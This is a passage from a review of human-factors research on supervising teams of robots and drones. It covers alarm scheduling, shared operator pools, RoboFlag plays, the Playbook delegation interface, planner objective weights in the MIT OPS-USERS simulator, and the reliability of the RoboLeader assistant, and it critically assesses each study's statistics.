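Two of these differences are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the paper's summary table lists both as effects. One is from the comparison between shortest first and oldest first, the most direct test of whether the better order leads to more repairs, where the gain was 1.3 repairs per session (p = .057). Differences in distance travelled (p = .186) and in how long failed robots waited for attention (p = .183) were not significant either.

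In 2012, Chien and colleagues concluded from this experiment that operators' attention can be scheduled effectively, because the shortest-first display was never the worst. Lewis and colleagues later concluded that the two alarm experiments together did not confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis. The later conclusion seems more accurate, because shortest first should have beaten the full list on repairs, and at best it tied. Operators using shortest first did miss fewer victims and report less frustration (p = .004) than those using the full list. Showing the oldest request first led to fewer repairs and more false marks than the full list, but also to the fewest missed victims, perhaps because those operators gave less attention to the repair panel.

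Switching tasks may be harder when someone else chooses the moment and the task, which could explain why telling operators where to look makes them less efficient. Another possible explanation is that the machine sends operators to distant robots, so each switch means learning a new part of the building. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, the distances were nearly the same with the full list and with single requests (p = .457). In the second, they did not differ significantly among the three displays (p = .177). Distance does not appear to be the reason, and Lewis and colleagues left the question open.

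### Two operators with 24 robots

Two operators can each have a fixed set of robots, or both can serve all the robots as a shared pool. A pool should even out the work, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a queue. One operator may also see a victim that the other missed. But each has to keep track of twice as many robots and avoid duplicating the other's work.

In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) compared pairs of operators who controlled twelve robots each with pairs who shared all 24, using manual waypoints. The pairs with separate robots searched a slightly larger area but did not find more victims. The later experiment by Lewis and colleagues repeated the comparison with both manual waypoints and automatic path planning. Sharing robots caused confusion over the map. According to Wang and colleagues, operators deleted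 nearly half of the victim marks when they shared robots, compared with about 16% when each had their own.

The pairs in the pool chose how to share the robots. With automatic planning, eight of the 15 pairs controlled all the robots jointly, three split them, and four mixed the two approaches. With manual waypoints, nine of 15 split the robots and three controlled them jointly. Joint pairs found more victims (p = .012) and marked them more accurately (p = .045), but they also missed more victims (p = .001). This is weak evidence for joint control, because most of the joint pairs had automatic planning and most of the split pairs did not, and automatic planning by itself had the same three effects. An analysis that accounted for the type of planning still found a difference between the strategies in victims found per square metre (p = .042), but better pairs may have chosen to work jointly.

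### What automatic planning improved

The path planner chose points where the robots' shared map was most uncertain and where no other robot planned to go. It then searched for the route that would add the most information to the map. It used only laser data and did not consider what the cameras would see, so it might have produced routes with poor views of the rooms. The 30 pairs in the shared pool, each searching for 25 minutes, had these results.

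| Average per pair | Automatic planning | Manual waypoints | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, square metres | 730 | 639 | < .001 |
| Victims found | 15.9 | 12.3 | .003 |
| Error in marking victims' positions | 0.52 | 0.67 | .002 |
| Victims missed on camera | 69.7 | 43.1 | < .001 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31.4 | 18.6 | .003 |

Performance improved mainly because the robots kept moving. Under manual control, an average of six to eight robots per pair stopped for good after one set of waypoints, and another three or four never received any (Wang and colleagues give two sets of figures). Operators found almost the same number of victims per square metre in both conditions (p = .640), so the planner helped by bringing more rooms in front of the cameras rather than by improving the search of each room.

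Judging by the last two rows, the operators seem to have understood less of what they saw. They missed 62% more victims on camera, while the area grew by only 14%. (The counts of missed victims are so high that they probably include the same victim several times.) Marking a victim also took much longer. An operator who has set a robot's route knows roughly where it is and which way it is heading. With automatic planning, the operator has to work this out after noticing the victim, while 23 other robots keep moving. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner relieved operators of so much work that their overall results improved even though they knew less about the building.

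Operators with automatic planning may have been slower at marking because they took more care, not because they had weaker situation awareness, since they also placed their marks more accurately. The evidence for weaker situation awareness is indirect, because nobody stopped the search to ask operators where their robots were. Extra care is a less convincing explanation for the missed victims, but constantly moving cameras may have contributed, since they give an operator less time to notice anyone.

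### Suggested and forced switches

An operator can also spend too long on one robot. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey used the same simulator to study both this problem and how to divide robots between operators. Twenty-four pairs of operators each supervised 24 robots with automatic path planning. In half of the pairs, each operator had twelve robots, an arrangement Gao and colleagues call sectors. In the other half, the two operators shared all 24.

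Each pair completed three 25-minute searches. One had no prompts, and in another, a beep and a message suggested moving on when an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot. In the third, the system also switched the operator to a randomly chosen robot five seconds after the prompt. Gao and colleagues chose 30 seconds partly because an earlier study had found that the chance of spotting a target declined after about 26 seconds. But in an earlier search-and-rescue experiment, operators had needed about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot, so a forced switch at 35 seconds could easily have interrupted an operator who was marking a victim.

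Neither kind of prompt, suggestion or forced switch, significantly changed how many victims operators found. In sector teams, operators without prompts marked a victim on the map an average of 103 seconds after the victim appeared on camera. This delay fell to 88 seconds with suggestions and rose to 129 with forced switches (p = .024). Gao and colleagues attribute the rise to interrupted work and the time needed to regain situation awareness. The prompts had no significant effect on this delay in pool teams, where one partner could deal with a victim while the other was busy.

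Pool and sector teams did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. Pool teams reported lower workload (p = .042), mainly because the more heavily loaded partner reported less of it (p = .012). They also talked for 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 for sector teams (p < .001). Pool teams that talked more made fewer errors, but this correlation does not establish that talking reduced errors.

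Gao and colleagues also built a computer model of the queues to see when sharing helps. When they made one operator up to six times slower, that operator was busy for about three times as long as the partner in a sector team, but only about one and a half times as long in a pool. Sharing brought little benefit when victims appeared evenly across both halves of the team, and in a pool a lazy operator could leave the work to the partner. The model reproduced the experiment's results, but this is only a modest test because they had fitted it to data from that experiment.

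### Failures that scheduling misses

Shortest first ignores how much work each robot loses while it waits. Sycara and Lewis describe one robot that has rolled over and cannot work until an operator rights it, and another that cannot get through a narrow gap and keeps exploring ground that the team has mostly covered. Suppose the first needs 90 seconds of attention, and the second needs 30 but does 80% of its normal work until the problem is fixed. If the operator helps the second robot first, the team loses the equivalent of 126 seconds of one robot's work. Helping the overturned robot first reduces the loss to 114 seconds, even though that robot takes longer to fix.

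Alarms for failed robots also do not alert operators to victims. A working robot can drive past a person without anyone noticing, and the main task in all these experiments depended on someone looking at the right picture in time. Sycara describes a different kind of queue, in which software saves camera frames and ranks them by how much of the map each shows that earlier frames did not. In one test, the first 10 frames covered 70% of what six robots had filmed in 15 minutes, and 100 frames covered 99%, though a victim in the last 1% would still have gone unseen. Operators using this queue made fewer errors with no loss in performance, and they could study a picture after the robot had moved on.

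The hardest failures to handle are those the robot does not detect. It sends no request for help, and the status panel presumably still shows it as working. A robot whose wheels are spinning on loose rubble may register progress, and a frozen camera image of an empty corridor looks the same as a live one. Repair scheduling cannot help with these failures because the robot never joins the repair queue.

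Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, simulated such silent failures with 48 students and six robots. The system reported either 90% or 50% of failures, and showed operators either the full list or only the shortest repair. Each robot's route contained four failures, 24 in all, so at 50% about a dozen went unreported. They had expected the shortest-first display to do better, but Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in an earlier report of the same comparison, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, found the two displays equivalent. Reliability made more difference. With 90% of failures reported, operators responded to failures sooner and resolved them more successfully, but they also reported a higher workload because they received more alerts. An operator who has few alerts and a light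 workload may therefore still have several stopped robots.

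## Plays: the RoboFlag experiments on delegating named plans

Operators in the search-and-rescue experiments attended to robots one at a time, as each one failed or filmed a victim. With a play, an operator can direct a whole group at once. Researchers tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person leads a team of robots against an opposing team of the same size.

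Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, took delegation between people as their model. They argue that a supervisor and a subordinate need to share a hierarchy of tasks, in which each large task breaks down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then hand over work at whichever level suits the situation, much as a coach can call a play by name because the players already know its parts. Miller and Parasuraman call such automation adaptable because the operator decides how much to hand over. In adaptive automation, the machine decides, for example when it detects signs that the operator is overloaded.

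### One play, opened level by level

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype called Playbook for planning missions of unmanned combat aircraft. It offered three plays, one of which was Airfield Denial, an attack meant to stop an enemy from using an airfield. Opened up, the play looks roughly like this:

- Airfield Denial: target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point
  - Fly in: in formation or dispersed
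    - Take off: altitude limit
    - Fly to a location, once or several times
  - Suppress air defences: optional, before or during the attack
  - Attack
  - Fly out

The operator has to supply the four places on the first line, usually by clicking on a map. An operator in a hurry can then press "Finish Plan", and the planning software picks the aircraft and fills in the rest. Five selections, presumably the play's name and the four places, can be enough for a plan with several aircraft.

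An operator with more time, or less confidence in the software, can open "Fly in", choose a dispersed approach and set an altitude limit for take-off. Any plan the software produces must then keep to that limit. If the operator's choices rule out every plan, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports this.

Developers write the plays, their sub-tasks and the permitted variants long before any mission. In this prototype, the operator also made every choice before take-off. Live use was still under development and raised new problems. For example, an aircraft already circling should skip the take-off, so the software has to compare the play with what the aircraft is doing.

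Miller wanted operators to be able to state a goal, order a plan, require or forbid particular steps, and set priorities. The Playbook prototype let them order a plan and require steps, but not forbid anything. An operator who wanted to keep the aircraft out of a valley would have had to specify a route around it.

### Waypoints, plays or both

RoboFlag's plays were simpler, and operators called them during the game. Shankar, Jin and colleagues describe the main ones in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users’ Situational Awareness*. Circle Offense and Decoy and Attack both send robots to capture the opponents' flag. Patrol makes a robot guard the centre line on its own side, Guard Position makes it hold a chosen spot, and Chaser makes it pursue the nearest opponents. The operator can also set a destination by hand, in effect a waypoint. Robots can travel 30 metres before they must return to their home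 zone to refuel.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, ran three experiments in which people directed teams of up to eight robots. In the first, participants could not predict whether their opponents would be offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

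The advantage of having both may come from using plays to handle ordinary situations quickly and waypoints to correct what the plays get wrong. Furukawa similarly argues in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* that performance suffers more with less flexible interfaces when the automation works poorly or something unexpected happens.

Furukawa took part in the third experiment, which compared eight interfaces that differed in the commands they offered and in how many robots could receive a command at once. Besides waypoints and plays, some interfaces had "super-plays" (offence, defence or mixed), which combined several plays for a group of robots.

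| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | restricted | restricted | flexible |
| Plays | restricted | not tested | flexible |
| Super-plays | not tested | restricted | flexible |
| All three | not tested | not tested | flexible |

People did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but according to Parasuraman and colleagues, this advantage disappeared with eight. Furukawa describes the advantage with eight robots once as "somewhat reduced" and once as eliminated. Participants reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and a higher workload with waypoints alone than when they had plays.

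These experiments support using plays to supplement waypoints, at least for small teams. They hardly tested the other half of the theory, in which an operator specifies details within a play, because RoboFlag's plays were largely ready-made behaviours.

### When choosing is itself work

An operator with the most flexible interface first chooses a waypoint, a play or a super-play, and then chooses which robots will carry it out. Four robots can form 15 groups, and eight can form 255. Operators don't compare all 255 during a game, but they still have to choose one while the opponents keep moving.

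Furukawa suspected that this extra work cancelled the benefit of flexibility with eight robots, and built a computer model of the operator to check. The model simulated a minute of the game 1,000 times for each interface and team size. Furukawa assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they have to step in more often with eight robots. With a free choice of group, for example, the probability of having to step in was set at 10% for plays with four robots and 20% with eight. For waypoints it was 20% and 40%.

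The simulated workload mostly followed the pattern of the participants' own ratings and was high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. It was much too low for the interfaces that commanded all robots together, until Furukawa raised the probability of intervening for those interfaces and reran the model.

This is weak support for the explanation. Furukawa assumed in the model that choosing burdens the operator, so the model could only show that such a burden is consistent with the ratings. The experiment cannot isolate the burden either, because a team of eight also faced eight opponents instead of four, and operators may have had less time for everything.

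Supporters of delegation acknowledge the problem. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, list higher or unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007). They also describe the body of research on supervising unmanned vehicles as small and the capture-the-flag task as relatively simple. They had not yet tested their proposed interface, which includes an on-screen assistant that suggests the operator's next action. The operator can turn the assistant off.

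An assistant that recommends plays could reduce the work of choosing, but people tend to follow bad suggestions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units with enemy units on a simulated battlefield. Some participants had an aid that recommended or ranked the options. When its advice was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply, and the effect was stronger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Accuracy did not fall in this way when the aid only listed the options with relevant facts, such as distances. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that people who receive recommendations may stop looking for alternatives of their own. The assistant could therefore weaken the operator's judgement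 about which play to call, which is the main decision that delegation leaves to the operator.

A more modest remedy is to make plays easier to find. RoboFlag's original screen listed its play buttons in no particular order. Shankar and colleagues sorted them into offence, defence and general commands, and moved rarely used settings out of sight. On a seven-point scale, 24 participants rated their overall situation awareness at 3.2 with the old screen and 5.1 with the new one. A further version, which used each robot's colour to show its fuel and its shape to show the type of play, scored 5.3, which was not significantly higher. However, everyone used the old screen first, as training, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. Shankar and colleagues did not record game scores, so it is unclear whether the participants also played better.

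Letting the machine choose would remove this work. But Freedy and colleagues argue that if automation changes without the operator's approval or knowledge, the harm from its unpredictability may outweigh its benefit. On this view, operators must do the work of choosing to know what the machine is supposed to be doing. The RoboFlag results suggest that this work is worthwhile with four robots, but they do not support the same conclusion for eight.

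### When no play fits

Users of the Playbook prototype could not define a new top-level play, although Miller intended to allow this. The planner's feasibility check is little help in a new situation, because a feasible plan can still be the wrong one. An operator who can set waypoints can always improvise, but has to go back to directing robots in detail when the situation is least familiar.

People do improvise group plans. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with 80 people in all. One closely resembles the three-robot study by Crandall and colleagues, in which people stationed robots in different areas. Goodrich and colleagues call this a "zone defense" and see it as a simple play that operators invented because serving each robot in turn had become too much work. They conclude that an interface should let operators change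 how they manage the team, as well as how autonomous each robot is.

The same strategy reappeared in another of the experiments, this time as a way to tag opponents. Eleven people each led three robots against three opponents, and tagging an opponent required two robots to be close to it at the same time. When participants had to drive the robots by hand, they tended to spread them evenly through the maze and then chase an opponent towards another of their robots. No designer had written this play, and participants had to carry it out by hand every time because they could not save it and call it by name.

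### When a play unfolds differently

In two of the five versions of the hunting game, participants could also use a command called Team-Move, which sent the whole team to a point, where the robots roughly resumed their starting formation. Each robot followed its own path, so in all but simple mazes they converged on the point from different directions. During a hunt, operators needed to know that the robots might not travel side by side.

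The robots' behavior after a Team-Move also mattered. Now and then, a game of Tetris interrupted the participants, who could neither watch nor command their robots until it was over. In one version, the robots stopped after completing a Team-Move. Very few people used the command, and those who did were effective while they were watching but ineffective during interruptions. In the other version, the robots went back to wandering and following opponents by themselves, and more people used the command.

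Goodrich and colleagues compared this second version with one that had the same individual behaviours but no Team-Move. With Team-Move, the robots detected opponents less often while participants were attending to them, but much more often during interruptions. Goodrich and colleagues interpret this to mean that participants used their time to plan, and that the plans kept working when they looked away. This is plausible, but a study with eleven participants doesn't establish it.

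An operator who looks away may also be slow to notice that something has gone wrong. In the first of the four experiments, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. Without an alarm, those using waypoints took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot than those driving it by hand. An alarm with a sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. But an alarm for stopped robots would not alert the operator to a robot that is correctly carrying out the wrong play.

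A play already under way may be hard to correct even when the operator notices in time. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) describes an arrangement in which the machine proceeds unless the supervisor overrides it. He concedes that the supervisor may not be able to step in soon enough, and that stepping in could make the system unstable. Playbook does not address either problem directly, and Miller leaves them to the supervisor, who he says "might need some assistance".

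### What the operator can do without

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) says that if automation is to save operators any mental work, they usually cannot know everything it does and why. He argues that delegation should determine what the machine has to communicate. For example, an operator who has set an altitude limit needs to hear if an aircraft cannot keep to it, but may not need to hear about every turn.

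The last experiment by Goodrich and colleagues offers some support for this. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to cross risky terrain and reach three places at the same time or in a set order. For each robot, software worked out the possible paths and arrival times, and gave each combination a cost that depended on how much risk the robot faced and for how long. If several paths led to the same arrival time, the software kept only the cheapest. The participants then chose a plan through four different screens:

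- a graph of cost against arrival time for each robot
- a map on which they could change one robot's path, while the other paths adjusted to keep the timing right
- a list of possible arrival times
- bars for the cost to each robot and to the whole team, which participants could drag up or down

Participants found the map significantly harder to use than the other screens, and clicked more with it. The plans they made with it also had significantly higher costs. The map saved time only when parts of the terrain were off limits. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that an operator managing a group may do better by adjusting qualities of the whole plan, such as its cost and timing, than by altering the robots' paths.

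Three of the screens in this experiment left out the paths, so the operators had not overlooked them. People planned better without the paths, which makes sense because the software had already ranked them by the same measure the researchers used to score the plans. Anyone who changed a path on the map could easily move to one that scored worse. In a real mission, the operator may have a good reason to do so, and Goodrich and colleagues give the example of accepting more risk for a disposable robot.

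The cost is also only as accurate as the software's terrain information. If a road has become dangerous since someone last updated the risk map, the cost bars won't change, and an operator who sees only the bars can't tell that a robot's path follows that road.

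## Automated planners: the operator sets the weights of the goals

In the last experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, participants could drag bars to trade a plan's cost against its timing, but the software's definition of cost stayed fixed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let operators change the software's criteria for a good plan. Their automated planner assigned tasks to four simulated vehicles and proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, alter or reject.

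### How a weight changes a plan

To choose among many possible plans, a planner gives each one a score. The formula for the score is the objective function, and it is often a weighted sum. For each goal, the planner works out how well a plan would serve it and multiplies the result by a weight, which stands for the goal's importance. With two goals,

score = coverage weight × coverage + tracking weight × tracking

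and the planner picks the plan with the highest score.

In this invented example, a drone searching a district has found a suspicious car. It can keep searching, which would score 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for tracking, or follow the car, which would score 0.1 for coverage and 0.7 for tracking.

| Coverage weight | Tracking weight | Score for searching | Score for following | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
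| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 | search |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 | 0.04 + 0.42 = 0.46 | follow |

Moving 0.1 from one weight to the other reverses what the drone does, but many changes of that size would have no effect. If the two weights add up to 1 and the coverage weight is *w*, searching scores 0.2 + 0.6*w* and following scores 0.7 − 0.6*w*. The two tie when *w* is 5/12, or about 0.42. The operator could lower *w* from 0.9 to 0.5 in four steps of 0.1 and the drone would keep searching, but a fifth step would send it after the car. An operator who had concluded from the first four steps that the weight hardly matters would not expect this.

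The tipping point also moves during the mission. Suppose the car drives into streets that no drone has searched, so that following it now scores 0.3 for coverage instead of 0.1. The two options then tie at a coverage weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.45, the drone now follows the car, although it kept searching at that same weight a minute earlier. To predict the effect of a new weight, the operator needs to know which options the drone has at that moment and how close their scores are.

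The drone's choice also depends on how the designers measured each goal. If they count coverage as a share of a map twice as large, the coverage scores halve. With equal weights, searching then scores 0.30 and following 0.375, so the drone follows the car. Equal weights therefore make two goals equally important only if their scales are comparable, and an operator cannot tell that from two sliders. With several drones, following a car is also worth less if another drone is already following it.

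People do not naturally plan by assigning weights to goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues cite a study by Hanson and colleagues in which operators planning drone routes thought mostly about overall goals and tactics, and less about numerical optimisation.

In an experiment by Forest and colleagues, six people planned a mission for several drones before it started. On some screens, they could change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions stressed target value and mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a screen without adjustable weights, although participants gave their highest ratings to the screen with the most control. Afterwards they said they had also considered other factors, such as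 how much risk they were willing to take. They may have planned worse with the weights, or they may have planned well for goals that the researchers did not score. Six people are too few to tell which. Participants also had up to 15 minutes for each plan, which an operator does not have during a mission.

### Four vehicles and a schedule to approve

In the MIT simulator, OPS-USERS, a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone looked for moving targets on land and water. The operator labelled each target as friendly, hostile or unknown, gave it a priority, and had to approve every missile launch. The operator could also mark an area to search but could not send a particular vehicle there. The vehicles bid for tasks, and each task went to the highest bidder.

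A schedule screen showed the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working copy. The operator could change the working copy by dragging an unassigned task into it. The planner then either scheduled the task or rejected it, for example because no vehicle had enough fuel.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, the operator chose before launch whether each vehicle would circle or search when it had time to spare. Also before launch, a mission planner estimated how fast the targets would move. The software used this speed to update a map of where undiscovered targets might be. If the estimate was too low, the map would understate the chance that a target had moved into ground the vehicles had already searched.

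The designers also limited searching vehicles to planning four waypoints ahead, because computing time grows exponentially with the path's length. A vehicle could therefore overlook a promising area on the far side of the map, but the operator could correct this by marking the area as a search task.

### Agreeing to look at a new plan

The planner could find a better schedule, by its own score, about every ten seconds, which is too often for anyone to review them all and also identify targets. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the system should prompt operators to review a new schedule. A button turned green and a sound played every 30, 45 or 120 seconds to announce one. Thirty-one people did one ten-minute session at each interval, and they could also open the schedule screen whenever they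 liked.

Rapid replanning could raise workload so much that the whole system performed worse. Cummings and her co-authors grouped the 31 participants by behaviour and found that only nine had reviewed schedules when prompted, as instructed. The other 22 largely ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and they performed significantly worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative also increased their workload.

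The nine people whom Cummings and her co-authors called "consenters" consented only to when they would look at a new schedule. They changed about 30% of the schedules they were offered, so their success is not evidence that operators should simply accept what a planner proposes.

It also does not show that following prompts makes people perform better, because the participants chose whether to follow them. People who were quick with the interface may have followed the prompts because they had attention to spare. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, and participants with negative attitudes towards drones tended to do poorly.

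To find out what the nine operators had contributed, Cummings and colleagues had one person run 27 further sessions as an obedient operator who opened the schedule screen at every prompt, accepted every proposal, and marked search areas only when told to. At every prompt interval, the nine found over 20% more targets than this baseline, and up to 50% more. They also covered up to 30% more ground, though the difference was not significant with prompts every 120 seconds (p = .411).

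The operators' judgement made no measurable difference to how long the vehicles tracked known targets or how many hostile targets the vehicles destroyed (p = .974). This fits the nature of the tasks, since keeping several moving targets in view with four vehicles is mostly fast calculation, while finding undiscovered targets requires judgement about where they might be and when to look there again.

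The gain of up to 50% is probably more than an average operator would achieve, because the nine were the best performers of the 31. The obedient operator neither changed schedules nor added search areas, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these actions contributed to the gain.

With prompts every 120 seconds, the obedient operator's vehicles covered more area than with frequent prompts. New tracking and attack tasks had to wait for approval, and the vehicles probably searched in the meantime. The schedules themselves were not the reason for the greater coverage. The prompt interval thus changed the balance between searching and tracking, much as changing a goal's weight would.

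### Letting operators set the prompts

In an earlier experiment, the planner frustrated about 35% of participants, and many ignored the preset prompts. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) therefore gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or to switch the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

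People used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but the starting interval still influenced them. The interval averaged 65 seconds in sessions that started at 30 seconds and 102 seconds in sessions that started at 120 (leaving out the ten sessions in which someone switched the prompts off). Workload did not depend on the starting interval, although it had depended on the interval when intervals were fixed.

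People found the fewest targets, and kept track of them for the least time, in sessions that started at 30 seconds (both p < .001). They opened the schedule screen about as often in those sessions as in the others (p = .466), so reviewing too many schedules does not explain the result. The prompts may have interrupted other work. Whoever chooses the default before the mission affects the outcome even when the operator is free to change it.

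### Changing the goals during the mission

In the experiment on objective functions, Clare and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten. The first group had a planner with a fixed objective function. The second could choose one of five goals at a time, and the third could choose any combination of them. The goals were covering ground, searching areas that the operator had marked, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel.

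Each goal the operator chose had a weight of 1.0, and each of the others had a weight of 0.05, except destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when not chosen. Clare and colleagues ruled out finer settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. The coarse settings make some effects easier to predict. In the invented example, choosing only tracking gives searching a score of 0.24 and following a score of about 0.71, so the drone is far from the point where its choice would change. Choosing both goals gives scores of 1.00 and 0.80, and the drone keeps searching. The operator cannot tell the planner that tracking is only slightly more important than coverage.

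Operators also had to know what each goal excluded. When they prioritized covering ground, the vehicles ignored search areas the operator had marked and stopped actively tracking known targets.

Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In one the orders stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes:

- 0–5 minutes: cover as much ground as possible, with tracking a low priority, and destroy nothing
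- 5–10 minutes: search the two southern quarters of the map, then track known targets, and destroy nothing
- 10–15 minutes: track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets
- 15–20 minutes: destroy all hostile targets

The third set of orders ranks three goals, but neither interface allowed operators to rank goals. One group had to choose a single goal, and the other had to weight all its chosen goals equally.

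Over the whole mission, the three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, people who could choose only one goal found more targets than those with a fixed function (p = .012) or a free combination (p = .02). The orders for those minutes had one clear priority, which suited an interface that allowed only one goal.

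For the rest of the time, the restriction created extra work. People limited to one goal changed it 28.3 times per mission on average, while those who could combine goals made 12.4 changes. Three of the ten people limited to one goal, and nobody in the other groups, destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade it. Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching led to mistakes. This is plausible, but three people are weak evidence. If the three had been distributed among the groups at random, they would all have been in the same group about 9% of the time.

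The evidence that choosing goals improved situation awareness is somewhat better. Operators received intelligence about targets they had labelled as unknown and were supposed to correct the labels. Both groups that could choose goals relabelled targets more accurately than the group with a fixed function (p = .003 for combinations and .019 for single goals). Operators who could combine goals also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one (p = .013). They were also more accurate than the fixed-function group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .057), although Clare and colleagues describe it as significant in their discussion. The extra control did not make operators measurably busier.

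People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, though the groups' overall results were about the same. They were not significantly more satisfied with the plans. One of them found some of the planner's decisions obviously poor and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Operators can use weights to set the planner's priorities, but not to find out why a vehicle seems to be doing nothing.

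The comparison with the fixed function has a further problem, because the groups differed in the planner's scoring criteria as well as in who chose the weights. The fixed function scored schedules by the number and priority of their tasks and by how quickly vehicles could reach them, while the adjustable functions used the five goals. Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators helped by adapting the weights or started with better ones than the designers had chosen.

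### False alarms and misses

The perfectly obedient operator in the MIT study is an artificial case of over-reliance on automation. Some of the 22 people who did not keep to the prompts probably relied on the planner too little.

Such a planner needs well-chosen weights to give useful alerts. In the objective-function experiment, the system alerted the operator to a new schedule when it scored at least 5% better than the current one. Under the same rule, the operator of the invented drone would get no alert after the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, because following the car then scores only 4.5% better than searching. With badly chosen weights, a planner can also alert the operator to schedules that score higher without being better for the mission.

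Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory studied reliance more directly, with an assistant that gave advice of known quality. The assistant, RoboLeader (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), was an intelligent agent that coordinated a team of ground robots and changed their routes as the situation developed. In one of the experiments with it, people had to surround moving targets. They succeeded 63% of the time by themselves and 89% with RoboLeader's help, and they reported a lower workload with it.

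*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* reports an experiment in which participants managed four ground robots in a simulated military mission. RoboLeader was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors tended to be false alarms in some conditions and misses in others.

Two equally reliable assistants can require opposite habits from the operator, depending on the kind of error each makes. Suppose a robot might need a new route on 100 occasions and does need one on 50 of them. If all of the assistant's errors are of one kind, the numbers are as follows.

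| Assistant | Recommendations | Of these, unnecessary | Needed changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, false alarms only | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% reliable, misses only | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 10 | 0 | 40 |

With the false-alarm assistant, an operator can safely ignore the map until a recommendation arrives, but should then check the recommendation. At 60% reliability, that means checking 90 recommendations to find the 40 that are false alarms. An operator can easily be tempted to stop checking and either accept or dismiss them all.

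If the assistant's only errors are misses, every recommendation it makes is right, and checking them wastes time. The operator should instead watch the robots the assistant has reported nothing about. This habit is harder to keep up than checking recommendations, because nothing prompts it. The unreported failures in the search-and-rescue experiment by Chien and colleagues were misses of this kind.

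A designer can often make the assistant give fewer wrong recommendations but miss more, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence it requires before recommending anything. This threshold is an algorithmic parameter, usually set before the mission, and it determines whether the operator's attention will go to the assistant's messages or to the map. An operator who knows only that the assistant is "90% reliable" does not know which to check.

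The 60% level is below the threshold of about 70% under which aids were worse than having no aid in the studies that Wickens and Dixon pooled. But in the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, wrong advice did more harm when it came from the more reliable aid.

### Differences between operators

According to Chen and Barnes, spatial ability, attentional control and experience with video games may affect how well a person works with such an agent. Spatial ability is skill at picturing where things are and how they would look from another direction. Attentional control is the ability to concentrate on one thing and shift to another when necessary.

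*Roboleader*, another paper on the agent, describes an experiment with teams of four and eight robots. People with higher spatial ability detected more targets. Participants detected significantly fewer targets and had significantly worse situation awareness with eight robots than with four.

Some operators benefit more than others from added automation. In another RoboLeader experiment, raising the level of automation improved the performance of people with low spatial ability, but those with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level than at lower ones. RoboLeader also brought the situation awareness of people with low spatial ability nearly up to that of the others. More automation helped people who rated their own attentional control as high, but not those who rated it as low.

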